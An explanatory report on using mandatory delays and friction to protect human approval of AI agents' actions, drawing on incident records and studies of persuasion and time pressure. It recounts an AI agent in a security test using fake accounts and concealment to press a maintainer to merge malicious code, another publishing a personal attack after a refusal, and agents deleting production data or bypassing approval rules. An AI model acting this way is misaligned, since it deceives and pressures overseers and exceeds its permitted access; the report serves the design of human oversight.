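# Mandatory Delays and Friction as Protection for Human Approval of AI Agents' Actions

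## What approval steps, delays and friction are

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps using tools such as a shell, a browser or a payment service. Organisations that let agents act on anything valuable often require a person to approve certain actions before they run. People can approve actions too easily, particularly when the agent presses them to, and one proposed remedy is to slow the process down on purpose.

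Suppose an agent repairing a software company's billing system needs to change the production database, the live one that holds customers' records. The company doesn't let the agent make such a change alone, so it sends a request to the engineer on duty. The agent describes the change and says it must run within ten minutes or customers' payments will start to fail. The engineer can't tell from the message whether that deadline is real. She is the approver, the person whose consent the agent needs before it can make the change. The approval step is the point in the workflow where the agent must wait for her to accept or refuse the change.

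Developers tend to put approval steps where damage would be hard to repair. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026), a study of the written loops that keep coding agents working without step-by-step prompts, found human approval in 36% of them, concentrated on actions that were destructive, financial, external or in production. The reason is mostly speed. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, classified 695 documented incidents, and in one of them a coding agent on a routine task deleted a company's production database and all its volume-level backups in roughly nine seconds. No one can step in during nine seconds. In 60 of the incidents people could see the failure but had no meaningful chance to stop it, and 54 of those 60 involved agents working with high autonomy. (These are counts of publicised incidents, so they say little about how often such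 things happen.)

### From proposal to reversal

A request passes through five stages: proposal, presentation, decision, execution and, sometimes, reversal.

At the proposal stage, the agent tries to use a tool, and the surrounding software checks whether a person has to agree. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) says the software should ask a person if the estimated probability of success falls below a threshold, if the action is on a list of irreversible ones, or if it costs more than the agent may spend alone. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes another design, in which the software first blocks forbidden actions and lets low-risk ones through, then sends only the remainder to a person.

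The software then presents the proposed action to the user. *SemaClaw* (2026) describes a typical mechanism in a framework for personal agents. The software pauses the agent at the tool call, saves the tool's name, the proposed settings and a rationale, and sends them to the user. The agent's session stays available however long the user takes to answer, so the software in a system like this gives no reason to hurry. Any deadline has to come from the outside world or from the agent's account of it.

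The approver then decides, usually by accepting or refusing the action, though some platforms offer more options. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites Amazon's Bedrock Agents, where the person can also take back control and alter the action before it runs. It also finds that the major platforms are converging on the same approach, in which the agent resumes only after an explicit, recorded decision. An approved action then runs, and it may or may not be reversible.

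A mandatory delay is a period in this sequence that neither the agent nor the approver can shorten at will. It can occur at three points, and which point matters a good deal.

| Delay | Where it sits | In the database case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Waiting period | Before approval is possible | The "approve" button stays inactive for thirty minutes; "refuse" works at once |
| Hold | Between approval and execution | The engineer approves at 14:00 and the change runs at 14:30, unless someone withdraws the approval |
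| Cancellation window | After execution | The change runs at once, and the old version stays restorable for a day |

(Where a law imposes a waiting period or a cancellation window, the usual name is a cooling-off period.)

Only the cancellation window lets an action meet a real ten-minute deadline. The other two delay the action past the deadline, whether or not it is real. But a cancellation window requires that the action leave intact whatever is needed to undo it, and often it does not. The nine-second deletion erased the backups along with the database. In another incident that Wang and colleagues record, an agent clearing one project's cache erased a whole drive partition with a command that bypasses the recycle bin, and attempts at recovery largely failed. In a third, an agent exported 45,000 customer records from a financial firm, which no later step can undo. For actions like these,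 a delay helps only if it comes before execution.

The words "at will" in the definition also matter. If the engineer can dismiss the thirty-minute wait with a click, an agent that would have pressed her to approve can press her to skip the wait instead, so the delay doesn't protect her from that pressure.

### Costs in time and costs in effort

Friction is the broader term for any time or effort deliberately added between a request and its execution. Software designers normally try to remove friction, but the argument for adding it back is that small obstacles can interrupt automatic behaviour and give people a chance to reflect. *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (2026) calls such obstacles "microboundaries".

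A delay makes the approver wait, while other kinds of friction make her do something, such as type a reason, answer a question about the change, or find a second person to agree. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) list several kinds of friction for people who oversee agents. The approver could record her own view before she sees the agent's recommendation, or answer a question at a high-stakes moment, such as which assumption her approval rests on. They also suggest explicit verification before a consequential step, and an additional reviewer.

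A delay doesn't make the approver think, because she can spend thirty minutes on something else and then click "approve" exactly as she would have at the start. A step that requires effort, such as typing a reason, at least makes her do something, but she can just type "ok", and under pressure she may get through it in seconds. Delay and effort also affect different people. Typing a reason takes a minute of the engineer's time, whereas a half-hour hold also holds up everyone who is waiting for the billing system. Finding a colleague involves both delay and effort, and has the further advantage of bringing in someone whom the agent may not have addressed.

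More friction is not always better. *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) describes earlier work on brief pauses in conversations with AI, in which users skimmed when there was too little friction and found it a burden when there was too much. This gives reason to expect that approval steps also have an optimal amount of friction, but the work studied dialogue, so it doesn't establish what that amount is.

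Friction also has to apply to the agent, not just the person. Wang and colleagues discuss Amazon's coding agent Kiro, which in December 2025 inherited an engineer's elevated permissions, bypassed the sensible rule that normally required two people to approve production changes, and took a cloud service offline in mainland China for about thirteen hours.

### Four ways an approval goes wrong

Even when the step works technically and the request reaches the engineer, she can approve something she should have refused, for four fairly distinct reasons.

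The person asked to approve an agent's action may not read the request. After dozens of harmless requests, people approve by reflex, and *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that a system that asks more often can therefore be less safe. A delay alone looks like a weak remedy. Disabling the approve button for thirty minutes does not make anyone read the request, and if every request has a delay, waiting becomes part of the routine.

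She may read it but lack the knowledge to judge it. Mitchell and colleagues point out that the approver has to assess each decision as an expert in the task would, while keeping track of the agent's plan, earlier actions and present state. Even experienced developers rely too much on an agent when they work slightly outside their field, for example in an unfamiliar programming language. A delay could help if the engineer can use it to consult the documentation or someone who knows the database. If there is nobody to ask, waiting from 14:00 to 14:30 will not improve her judgment.

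A competent, attentive approver may still be misled by the request. It may omit that the change will delete a database table, or give false reasons for the change. Rereading a false summary for half an hour won't help her. She needs an independent check, meaning verification through a source or channel that the agent does not control. A delay can give her time for that check, but does not replace it. The delay could even do harm if the agent can keep sending her arguments during it.

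Or she may be hurried. She could read the request, understand it and check it, but she believes she has ten minutes, so she does some of this badly and skips the rest. A mandatory delay addresses this failure most directly, because it stops her from deciding in ten minutes. Hurry also contributes to the other three failures, since an engineer who is short of time reads less, looks up less and calls nobody. That is probably the best argument for delays in principle. But a delay should help with those failures only if hurry is what keeps her from reading and checking.

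Delays cannot prevent failures that don't depend on the approver's judgment. Wang and colleagues note that an agent can skip the approval step, and that the step can be missing for the one operation that matters.

### Where invented urgency belongs

An agent that states a deadline is trying to influence a decision, and there is nothing wrong with that as such. Philosophers usually distinguish three kinds of influence:

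- Rational persuasion offers a person relevant facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence, and leaves her free to weigh them.
- Manipulation influences a person's decision by deliberately getting around or weakening her capacity to reason.
- Coercion controls what a person does by force or threats.

The wording of the first two follows *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), and the wording of the third follows the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

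If payments really will fail in ten minutes, telling the engineer so is rational persuasion, even if the news is unpleasant. Invented urgency, a false or exaggerated claim that a decision cannot wait, is normally manipulation. Akbulut and colleagues include false urgency or scarcity among the eight manipulative cues they look for in a model's answers. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave, gives "creating false urgency" as an example of manipulating users against their own interests.

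An invented deadline is also an unusually clear case of manipulation, because it fits two families of theories that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) describes. One treats manipulation as trickery, which leads a person into a false belief or some other faulty state of mind. The other treats it as pressure, which gives saying no a downside but stops short of coercion. The trickery theories have trouble with nagging, which involves no trick, and the pressure theories have trouble with misdirection, which need not involve pressure. An invented deadline involves both, since the engineer comes to believe something false and that belief makes her expect bad consequences if she refuses.

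The encyclopedia quotes the philosopher Joseph Raz, whose remark shows most clearly how manipulation differs from coercion. He says manipulation leaves a person's options alone and "perverts the way that person reaches decisions". The message has persuaded the engineer that she cannot wait, although she can. It would be coercion if the agent threatened to stop the payments itself unless she approved.

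The definition of manipulation requires a deliberate act, but an agent may state a false deadline by mistake, for instance because it has misread a log. Whether that counts as manipulation is debatable. It hardly matters to the approver, because a false deadline hurries her just as much when it is a mistake. A mandatory delay has the advantage that it does not depend on her working out whether the deadline is real, mistaken or deliberately false. The drawback is that when the deadline is real, the payments fail while she waits.

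### Better decisions or later ones

Whether delays are worth that cost depends on a question of fact: does a delay improve the decision, or does it only postpone it?

A made-up example shows what it means for a delay to "improve" decisions. Suppose that 10 of 100 requests are harmful, and that an approver who decides at once approves 6 of the harmful ones and 85 of the 90 sound ones. If she still approves 6 and 85 after a delay, the delay has only postponed her decisions. If she approves 3 and 43, she has become more reluctant about everything. That prevents some harm but blocks much useful work, and the company could have got about the same result by randomly refusing half the requests she would have approved at once. If she approves 2 and 84, she has become better at telling harmful requests from sound ones. Only this last result is an improvement in judgement, and a study that counts just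 the refusals of harmful requests cannot distinguish it from reluctance. With a hold, a study should count the actions that finally run, since a withdrawn approval does no damage.

When a delay improves people's judgment, the cause may be the wait itself or what they do during it. *Who Thinks First?* (Su, Rimell and colleagues, 2026) shows how to separate the two, although it studied writing rather than approval. Its 398 participants wrote a short argumentative essay and then, without help, judged eight AI-generated passages, half of them flawed. In one group, an AI assistant would generate text only after the writer had written down a position and an argument for it. In another, the assistant became available after the same amount of time, whatever the writer had written. Participants who had to write their own argument first later judged the passages faster than those who only had to wait.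 They were about as accurate at spotting flawed passages and better at naming the kind of error. The participants who only had to wait were recruited separately and later, so assignment to the two groups was not random, which weakens the comparison.

A comparable test of approvers would need one group that decides at once, one that only waits, and one that waits and has something to check. Without the group that only waits, nobody could tell whether a good result came from the delay or the checking.

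## How AI agents put pressure on human approvers

Whether a delay protects an approver depends partly on what the agent does to her during the delay. In two incidents in 2026, agents put pressure on maintainers of open-source projects, where anyone can read the code and propose a change. The maintainer, often a volunteer, is the approver because she decides whether to merge the change into the project. Unlike in the billing example, the agents worked for strangers, and neither maintainer had agreed to supervise them.

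### False supporters for a malicious change

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, discovered the more serious case in its own systems. In July 2026 it was comparing two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an agent must solve a security challenge, such as finding a protected piece of data. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of them, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 in nine of its 43 runs and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in a single run. Most of the 19 came from one sustained effort by one Mythos 5 agent, so they are not independent events.

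That agent had wrongly concluded that a real programmer's project would give it a way into the simulated network. It proposed a change containing malicious code and used invented identities to press the maintainer to accept it. Sinan Can Demir, a student at the University of Texas at Dallas, recognised the code as malicious and warned the maintainer in the public discussion. In one reply, quoted in Constantin's *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (2026), the agent wrote, "I don't think your warning is fair." According to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026), after the warning the agent altered the change to hide what it had done, explained the malicious part as a leftover from private testing, and kept insisting that the maintainer merge it. The agent also used a second account to say that it had reviewed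 the change and found it useful.

Demir didn't know he was arguing with an AI, and he began to doubt his conclusion because two accounts disagreed with him. He regained his confidence after he ran the code in an isolated environment, used Claude to help evaluate it, and confirmed that he had been right. The maintainer closed the request for security reasons.

Demir had time to examine the change because nobody had merged it yet, but the agent used the same time to rewrite the evidence and bring in a supporter. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) reports that the attempt lasted 34 hours, far longer than a thirty-minute waiting period. The agent also tried to bypass the approver by sending the maintainer and another developer messages intended to get malicious code onto their machines. With their credentials, it could have merged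 the change itself, and a delay before the maintainer can approve would not have prevented that.

AISI cautions that it had deliberately given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse, a configuration the public cannot get. In some runs, a faulty task prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge without going beyond the intended scope, but some agents misbehaved even with correct instructions. Nobody had instructed the agent either to deceive people or to avoid doing so. AISI also can't be certain when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world. Its investigation found no resulting real-world harm, but it says that in several cases human vigilance only narrowly prevented it.

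Because of those conditions, the incident can't be used to estimate how often agents behave this way in ordinary work. It is better evidence that a capable model can come to use deceptive pressure on its own to finish a task. Anthropic also reviewed the incident later and called the model's behaviour severe, according to *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026).

### A public attack after a refusal

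In the other case, the pressure came after the approver had said no. Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts that is downloaded about 130 million times a month. The project requires a human who understands the code to take part in every new contribution. In February 2026, an agent operating under the name MJ Rathbun proposed a change to speed up part of the library, and Shambaugh closed it as a matter of routine.

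The agent responded by researching Shambaugh and publishing an attack on his character. According to his first post about the incident, the agent blamed his decision on ego, insecurity and fear of competition, presented invented details as fact, and used personal information it had found online. It then linked to the attack in a comment to him and added, "Judge the code, not the coder" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

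This principle sounds reasonable, but it left out why Shambaugh had refused the change. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), he explains that he had written up the task so that a beginner could learn from it, which took him longer than making the change would have. The maintainers later decided that the improvement was too fragile and machine-specific to be worthwhile, so they would not have merged it anyway.

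The agent failed to get its code accepted, but its account of the dispute persuaded people. Shambaugh, whom the agent had attacked, roughly estimates that a quarter of the comments he saw online took the agent's side. These comments generally came from people who had followed a link directly to the agent's blog, not to his post or the full discussion. An approver who knows only what the agent has told her is in much the same position.

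A mandatory delay before approval would not have helped Shambaugh, who had no difficulty deciding. The attack came after the refusal, and it may mainly affect the next maintainer, who now knows that refusing can lead to an attack. Protecting people from that kind of pressure probably requires an organisation that supports their refusals, or a way to refuse without becoming the agent's personal target.

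It is unclear how far the agent acted on its own. Its operator came forward anonymously and denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. The operator said they usually answered the agent's reports of comments on its work with "you respond, dont ask me". The file that defined the agent's personality described it as a "scientific programming God" and included an instruction not to stand down when it was right. Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote the attack without instruction or approval, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a human was posing as an agent.

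### Persuasion with and without manipulation

Both attempts failed, so the incidents are weak evidence of how often pressure succeeds. Experiments with large numbers of people are better evidence, although none of them had approvers as subjects.

The largest test of manipulation comes from Google DeepMind. Akbulut and colleagues ran nine studies with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India, using the company's Gemini 3 Pro model. The studies covered public policy, investment and health supplements. Participants gave an initial view on a scale from 0 to 100, received information that favoured one side, and gave their view again. They could then act on that view, for example by signing a petition or staking part of their payment.

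The control group read the information on cards, while the other participants discussed the topic with the model for at least five exchanges. In the unsteered condition, the model had a covert goal of promoting one option but was instructed not to invent misinformation or deceive the participant. In the steered condition, it was instructed to use specific manipulative cues, such as false promises or appeals to guilt.

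The clearest comparison concerns participants who started on the opposite side from the one being promoted. The table shows how many of them switched.

| Topic | Control (cards) | Unsteered model | Steered model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Investment | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health supplements | 46% | 41% | 55% |

In public policy and investment, both versions of the model changed more minds than the cards did, and the small differences between the versions could easily be chance. For investment, the odds of switching were about three times those in the control group, with or without steering. In health, only the steered model changed more minds than the cards did.

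The effects on behaviour were smaller. About 34% of the control group signed a petition, compared with 39% in the unsteered condition and 40% in the steered one. In the investment task, 52% of the control group staked their extra payment, compared with 60% and 62% in those two conditions. The studies found no clear effect on donations to policy campaigns or on either action offered in the health task. Results also differed between countries, particularly between India and the other two.

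Part of the effect may come simply from discussing the subject, because a conversation differs from a set of cards in more ways than manipulation. In the policy studies, participants were also not allowed to leave the browser window, so they could not look up the organisations asking for donations and were in the position of an approver who cannot make an independent check.

A language model searched the policy conversations for eight manipulative cues and found at least one in 30.3% of the steered model's responses and 8.8% of the unsteered model's. Despite this increase, steering made no detectable difference to how many people changed their minds about policy.

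One possible reason is that different cues may have opposing effects that partly cancel out. Participants were less likely to move towards the model's position in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to do so where it maligned other people or cast doubt on outside sources. But these are only correlations, not corrected for the number of comparisons, and the model may have appealed to fear because people were already resisting.

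Measurement error could also hide a relationship. The language model that counted the cues performed well on clear examples, but on a set of difficult ones it matched human judgments only 57% of the time. The unsteered model may also have argued well enough that manipulation added little.

If that last explanation is right, even a filter that removed all manipulative wording from requests would not fully protect approvers, because the agent could still argue well for a bad action.

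### Persuasion by volume

AI is very good at ordinary argument. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues report four preregistered experiments with 18,978 conversations. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after arguing about it by text with a person or an AI for a median of 14 minutes. The researchers instructed the AI to persuade by providing information and offered the human persuaders cash prizes of up to £1,000.

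The AI moved opinion 8.2 points further than ordinary online workers did, 5.6 points further than the winners of a persuasion tournament, and 4.6 points further than elite competitive debaters. The debaters included four world champions, had helped choose the issues, and had spent about eight hours on paid research. They moved opinion 8.3 points compared with a chat about an unrelated topic, so the AI's effect was roughly one and a half times theirs.

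In a later experiment, debaters who studied the AI's methods and practised against it still trailed it by 4.1 points. But when the researchers made the AI write at human length and speed, its advantage over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6). The debaters averaged 54 words per reply and took about 95 seconds over each, whereas the unrestricted AI produced 294 words almost at once.

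The advantage also held when the decision cost people money. In the last experiment, an AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations to Save the Children.

These results apply only partly to approval steps. The participants were members of the public discussing policy, whereas an engineer judging a database change knows her subject and has a duty to get it right. Knowing more about the issue protected participants only a little. The AI's advantage over human persuaders was 5.4 points among those who knew more and 7.0 among those who knew less. Participants also rated their opinions straight after the conversation, so the ratings don't show how long the change lasts.

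Even so, the speed result matters for friction because a delay that restrains only the approver leaves the agent free to fill the time with arguments. The agent's advantage apparently lies in producing a lot of material quickly. Limiting the length and pace of its messages would add friction for the agent too. The experiment restricted length and pace together, so it can't show whether restricting only one would be enough, and no participant was deciding whether to approve an action.

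### How much evidence there is of invented urgency

There is little direct evidence that AI agents invent deadlines to pressure approvers, as human fraudsters routinely do. AISI describes false identities and social engineering but no invented deadline, and Shambaugh's account of the matplotlib dispute doesn't mention one either. The agents in those cases relied on shame and on appearing to have support from others.

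The DeepMind study's cues included false urgency, but the most common were appeals to fear, maligning other people and appeals to guilt. The topics may partly explain this, since a model has much less basis for claiming a deadline when the subject is an opinion about railways or farm subsidies than when a production system is about to fail.

*CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark that scores false urgency as one of 15 manipulative strategies. It tested 13 models in 1,000 scenarios in which a user wants advice or support, for instance about a purchase or a career. Each model received a primary objective hidden from the user. Another model played the user for four turns, and an AI judge scored each conversation from 0 to 10 on each strategy. False urgency averaged below 1, while three other strategies averaged above 3, including a form of sycophancy (telling users what they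 want to hear).

False urgency was rare, but it may still have had some effect. Across 65 averages, one for each model in each type of scenario, higher scores for false urgency were associated with lower resistance in the simulated user (a correlation of −0.59). One extra point of false urgency was associated with a fall of about 0.04 on a resistance scale from 0 to 1, compared with about 0.13 for faking authority. Models that used one strategy may well have used others too, so these figures don't isolate the effect of urgency. The simulated user was also a language model, so its resistance is a poor guide to how a tired engineer would respond.

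The results also depend heavily on what the models were told to do. The DeepMind researchers ran extra conversations with simulated participants. In one version, the model was told only to help the person reach a decision, and manipulative cues appeared in 1.9% of its responses. The rate rose to 22.3% when the model had a covert goal but no instruction to manipulate, and to 64.5% when it was explicitly told to manipulate. Rates with real people were lower in the last two conditions, so the differences between the three figures matter more than their size.

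An agent waiting for approval falls somewhere between the first two versions. Nobody has told it to manipulate the approver, and its goal is usually not hidden, but it can't reach that goal unless she says yes. A model that only advises her has no goal that depends on her answer. It is therefore reasonable to expect more pressure from the agent than from an ordinary assistant, though no experiment here measured this.

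The case for designing against invented urgency currently rests on that expectation and on the fact that models can produce false urgency in conversation. There is no record of agents doing this to approvers, but that is only weakly reassuring, because an approver who believes a false deadline and approves in time never finds out that it was false. Organisations that log approval requests could investigate this with fairly little effort by collecting the deadlines their agents stated and checking each one against the system's own records, including the cases where the approver let the deadline pass.

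## What time pressure does to a decision

An approver who believes an invented deadline decides sooner. How much this harms her decision depends on how she would have used the remaining time. A model from mathematical psychology describes this fairly precisely and also shows when extra time makes a decision worse.

### How evidence adds up

The drift-diffusion model treats a choice between two options as a running total of noisy evidence. In the billing example, the engineer might be judging whether the agent's change is safe. Her total, x, starts at zero, rises with evidence for the right answer and falls with evidence for the wrong one. In each short interval dt, x changes by v·dt plus a random amount with mean zero and variance σ²·dt. The drift rate, v, is how strongly the evidence favours the right answer on average, and σ is the amount of noise. She decides correctly if x reaches +a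 first and incorrectly if it reaches −a first. The bound, a, is the amount of evidence she requires before deciding.

Noise sometimes carries the total to the wrong bound. A higher bound makes this less likely, because over a time t the drift adds up to vt while the noise typically grows only with the square root of t. The price is a slower decision. Bogacz, Brown and colleagues (2006), in *The Physics of Optimal Decision Making*, give formulas for both, which in the notation used here are:

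accuracy = 1 / (1 + exp(−2va/σ²))

mean decision time = (a/v) · tanh(va/σ²)

The table sets σ to 1 and measures time in arbitrary units.

| Bound a | Mean decision time | Correct if v = 0.5 | Correct if v = −0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.9 | 73% | 27% |
| 2 | 3.0 | 88% | 12% |
| 3 | 5.4 | 95% | 5% |

With v at 0.5, more deliberation improves accuracy, but by less each time. Raising the bound from 1 to 2 adds 15 percentage points of accuracy and about two units of time. Raising it from 2 to 3 adds only 7 points and takes slightly more extra time than the first increase.

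A drift rate of −0.5 means that the evidence the engineer sees is misleading, as it would be if the agent's summary gave false reasons for the change. At a bound of 2, she is right only 12% of the time. With a higher bound, she would weigh the same evidence more carefully and be wrong more often.

Her overall accuracy could hide this. Suppose nine requests in ten come with honest evidence and one comes with misleading evidence. Raising the bound from 1 to 3 then lifts her overall accuracy from 68% to 86%, while her accuracy on requests with misleading evidence falls from 27% to 5%.

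These figures are illustrative and don't measure real approvers. Psychologists use the model mainly for perceptual choices that people make in about a second, such as which way a cloud of dots is moving. The model also assumes that new evidence keeps arriving at a steady rate, but a written request may have little left to take in after a second reading.

### Time available and time required

"Time pressure" can mean a real limit on time or the feeling of being hurried. A limit matters when the task takes longer than the time available. If the engineer needs four minutes to check the change, a ten-minute deadline gives her enough time, although she may still feel rushed and skip half the check. If she needs 25 minutes, she can't finish within the deadline even if she feels calm.

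In the model, a person who feels hurried may lower her bound and settle for less evidence. A hard limit instead makes her answer at some time T with whatever evidence she has gathered. Bogacz and colleagues' formula gives her accuracy under a hard limit as Φ(v√T/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With v at 0.5 and σ at 1, she would be right 69% of the time after one unit of time, 84% after four and 93% after nine.

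If nothing happens when an invented deadline expires, it has taken none of the engineer's time away, and it can only work by making her feel hurried. In the model, a waiting period guarantees her a minimum of available time but doesn't raise her bound. (A wait might also let her alarm fade, which is a separate effect.)

Experimenters can make people feel time pressure without setting a real deadline. In *Ubiquitous Working*, a study of concentration and decision-making in different surroundings, the experimenter told some participants that the room was reserved for another experiment and that they would need to hurry. An egg timer ticked where they could hear it but not see its display, and it never rang.

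Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, show that visible clocks can make people decide faster but less well. In their second experiment, 316 online participants each had 20 minutes to solve logic puzzles in which they prescribed medicines to sick aliens. Some saw no clock, while others saw one counting down the session and another counting down a "recommended" 60 seconds per puzzle, which they were free to exceed. Among participants without AI help, those with clocks spent an average of 44 seconds per puzzle and scored 0.51 out of 1, compared with 86 seconds and 0.66 for those without clocks.

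That is a large drop, given that the clocks didn't reduce the time people had. But the groups without AI help were small, and in an earlier experiment, unaided scores were nearly the same when 159 people alternated between blocks with and without clocks (0.59 and 0.58).

Hurrying may also have been a sensible choice. At 44 seconds each, a participant gets through about 27 puzzles in 20 minutes, compared with 14 at 86 seconds, and so gets more of them right in total. Trading accuracy for speed makes sense when mistakes do little harm and there are always more puzzles, but not when a single mistaken approval can delete a production database.

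In the alternating experiment, participants who had worked against the clocks just once kept working quickly after the clocks disappeared, an effect the designers hadn't planned for. If approvers behave the same way, a run of urgent requests could make the engineer hasty with the next one, even if it comes with no deadline.

### Spotting fraud in a hurry

Phishing emails imitate a trusted sender to get money, passwords or other information. Deciding whether an email is phishing is fairly close to the approver's task, because both involve telling harmful requests from sound ones. Jones, Towse and colleagues (2019), in *Email fraud*, asked 224 university students and staff to rate 36 emails, half of them phishing. One group had to finish in five minutes, while the other worked at its own pace and took 10 to 15 minutes.

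Jones and colleagues measured performance with d′ ("d-prime"), which compares how often a person flags phishing emails with how often they flag genuine ones. A score of zero means the person can't tell them apart. The unhurried group scored 1.19 and the hurried group 1.00. On a related measure, given one phishing email and one genuine email at random, unhurried participants would rate the phishing email as more suspicious about 76% of the time, and hurried participants about 73%. Having at most half the time made people only slightly worse at the task.

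Jones and colleagues also discuss an earlier experiment by Yan and Gozu, in which people who read carefully identified more fraudulent emails than people who answered at first glance. The experiment included no genuine emails, so the careful readers may have been more suspicious of every email rather than better at telling fraudulent emails from genuine ones.

The time limit was much looser in Lyu, Gao and Zhang (2025), *The impact of time pressure and type of fraud on susceptibility*. The researchers timed 85 people who judged 16 online scenarios without a limit, then gave another 85 people roughly the average time for each scenario, rounded up (from 36.4 seconds to 40, for instance). A typical participant therefore had about as much time as they needed. Even so, the group with time limits scored higher on a questionnaire about felt pressure (24.29, against 18.25 for the group without) and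 had a lower d′ (1.70, against 2.49). These d′ values seem to be sums over two types of fraud, so they can't be compared directly with those for the emails.

Lyu and colleagues found that the time limit did harm only for frauds that threatened a loss, with no significant effect for frauds that offered a gain. They suggest that people immediately spot an offer that is too good to be true, whereas a threatened loss takes longer to examine and also alarms them into reacting quickly. The agent's warning that customers' payments will start to fail also threatens a loss. However, the study used only four fraudulent scenarios of each type, so the difference needs to be replicated with other material.

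A stated deadline can also put people on their guard. *Engineered Persuasion* (2026) examined how people judge AI-written phishing emails tailored to their targets. Of the comments that counted urgency for or against an email, 52.4% counted it in the email's favor and 47.6% against. One participant found that a 48-hour deadline made the message more realistic, while another asked, "Why must this be urgent? why the pressure?" This suggests that some approvers would treat a deadline from an agent as a reason to check. The comments don't show how many would, because people hurried by a deadline may not think to mention it.

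*Profiling User Vulnerability to Phishing Through Psychological and Behavioral Factors* (2026) found that users with longer reaction times were the best at detecting phishing emails. But these users were also more senior and worked more methodically, so their slowness may be a sign of care rather than the reason they did better.

### Relying on AI advice in a hurry

The agent has already recommended what the engineer should approve, so she doesn't start from a neutral position. Studies of people who receive AI advice are closer to her situation in this respect.

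*Deciding Fast and Slow* (2020) reports an experiment that in effect tested very short mandatory delays. Its 47 participants practised predicting whether students would pass a course, then made 36 predictions while seeing an AI's answer. The researchers told them that the AI was 85% accurate. In eight cases the researchers had reversed a correct AI prediction, choosing cases where participants had a reasonable chance of noticing. Each participant had 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds per case, depending on the block, and couldn't move on until the time was up.

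Participants disagreed with the reversed predictions 48% of the time when they had 10 seconds and 67% of the time when they had 25 seconds. In the other cases, disagreement stayed near 10% however long they had. The extra time therefore seems to have improved their judgement and not just made them more reluctant to agree, since they resisted only the bad advice more. The estimated gain was about one percentage point per second, but this is rough, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.1 to 1.8.

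Swaroop and colleagues found a similar effect with their clocks. Their AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, an acceptable but inferior one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. When the recommendation appeared together with the puzzle, participants copied wrong or inferior recommendations 41% of the time without clocks and 59% of the time with them.

Their average score barely changed, from 0.77 to 0.74, because copying the AI usually gave the right answer. An average like this would be misleading for approvals. If nearly all of an agent's requests are sound, an engineer who approves everything has an excellent record until a harmful request comes.

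Experts show the effect too, but more weakly. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology professionals to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimate shown. Half of the images came with a ten-second countdown. The researchers scored how far each final estimate had moved from the person's own earlier one towards the AI's, from 0 to 1. An expert who estimated 20% alone and 30% after seeing the AI's estimate of 40% would score 0.5. The average score rose from 0.48 without the countdown to 0.54 with it.

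Wrong advice overturned a correct judgement equally often with and without the countdown, in 19 of 280 estimates (about 7%) in each condition. A judgement counted as correct if it fell on the right side of a 25% threshold that matters for genetic testing. In these cases, estimates made under the countdown missed the true value by 27.8 percentage points on average, compared with 19.4 without it. Nineteen cases per condition are too few for a firm conclusion.

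In *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023) had participants form their own answer before seeing the AI's suggestion. By contrast with the other findings, participants who had longer to make the final decision were more likely to follow the AI. The effect of having longer to study the problem at the start depended on the task.

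These results may be consistent with each other if time pressure keeps people close to their starting point, which psychologists call an anchor. Adjusting away from an anchor takes some effort, and people tend to stop too early when time is short. Participants in Cao and colleagues' study started from their own answers, so time pressure would have protected those answers. In the other experiments, the AI's answer was on the screen from the beginning. The comparison within Swaroop and colleagues' study partly supports this explanation. Time pressure raised the rate of copying bad advice from 36% to 44% among participants who answered before seeing the AI's recommendation, a much smaller rise than the one from 41% to 59% among those who saw it from the beginning. Under this explanation, however, the rate should have fallen among those who answered first.

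If the explanation is broadly right, the engineer is more vulnerable. She usually first hears of the change from the agent's request, so her starting point is to approve it.

Surveys of this research disagree about how settled it is. *Offloading Score* (2026) lists seven studies as "robust evidence" that time pressure makes people rely more on external tools. It uses the effect to check a new measure of reliance, which should be higher for programmers who have one hour for a task than for those who have four. Rosbach and colleagues call the findings mixed, citing one study in which time limits increased dependence on automation and another in which people relied on it less when time was critical. "Mixed" seems the fairer description, since even the order in which people see the problem and the advice can matter.

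### When extra time adds little

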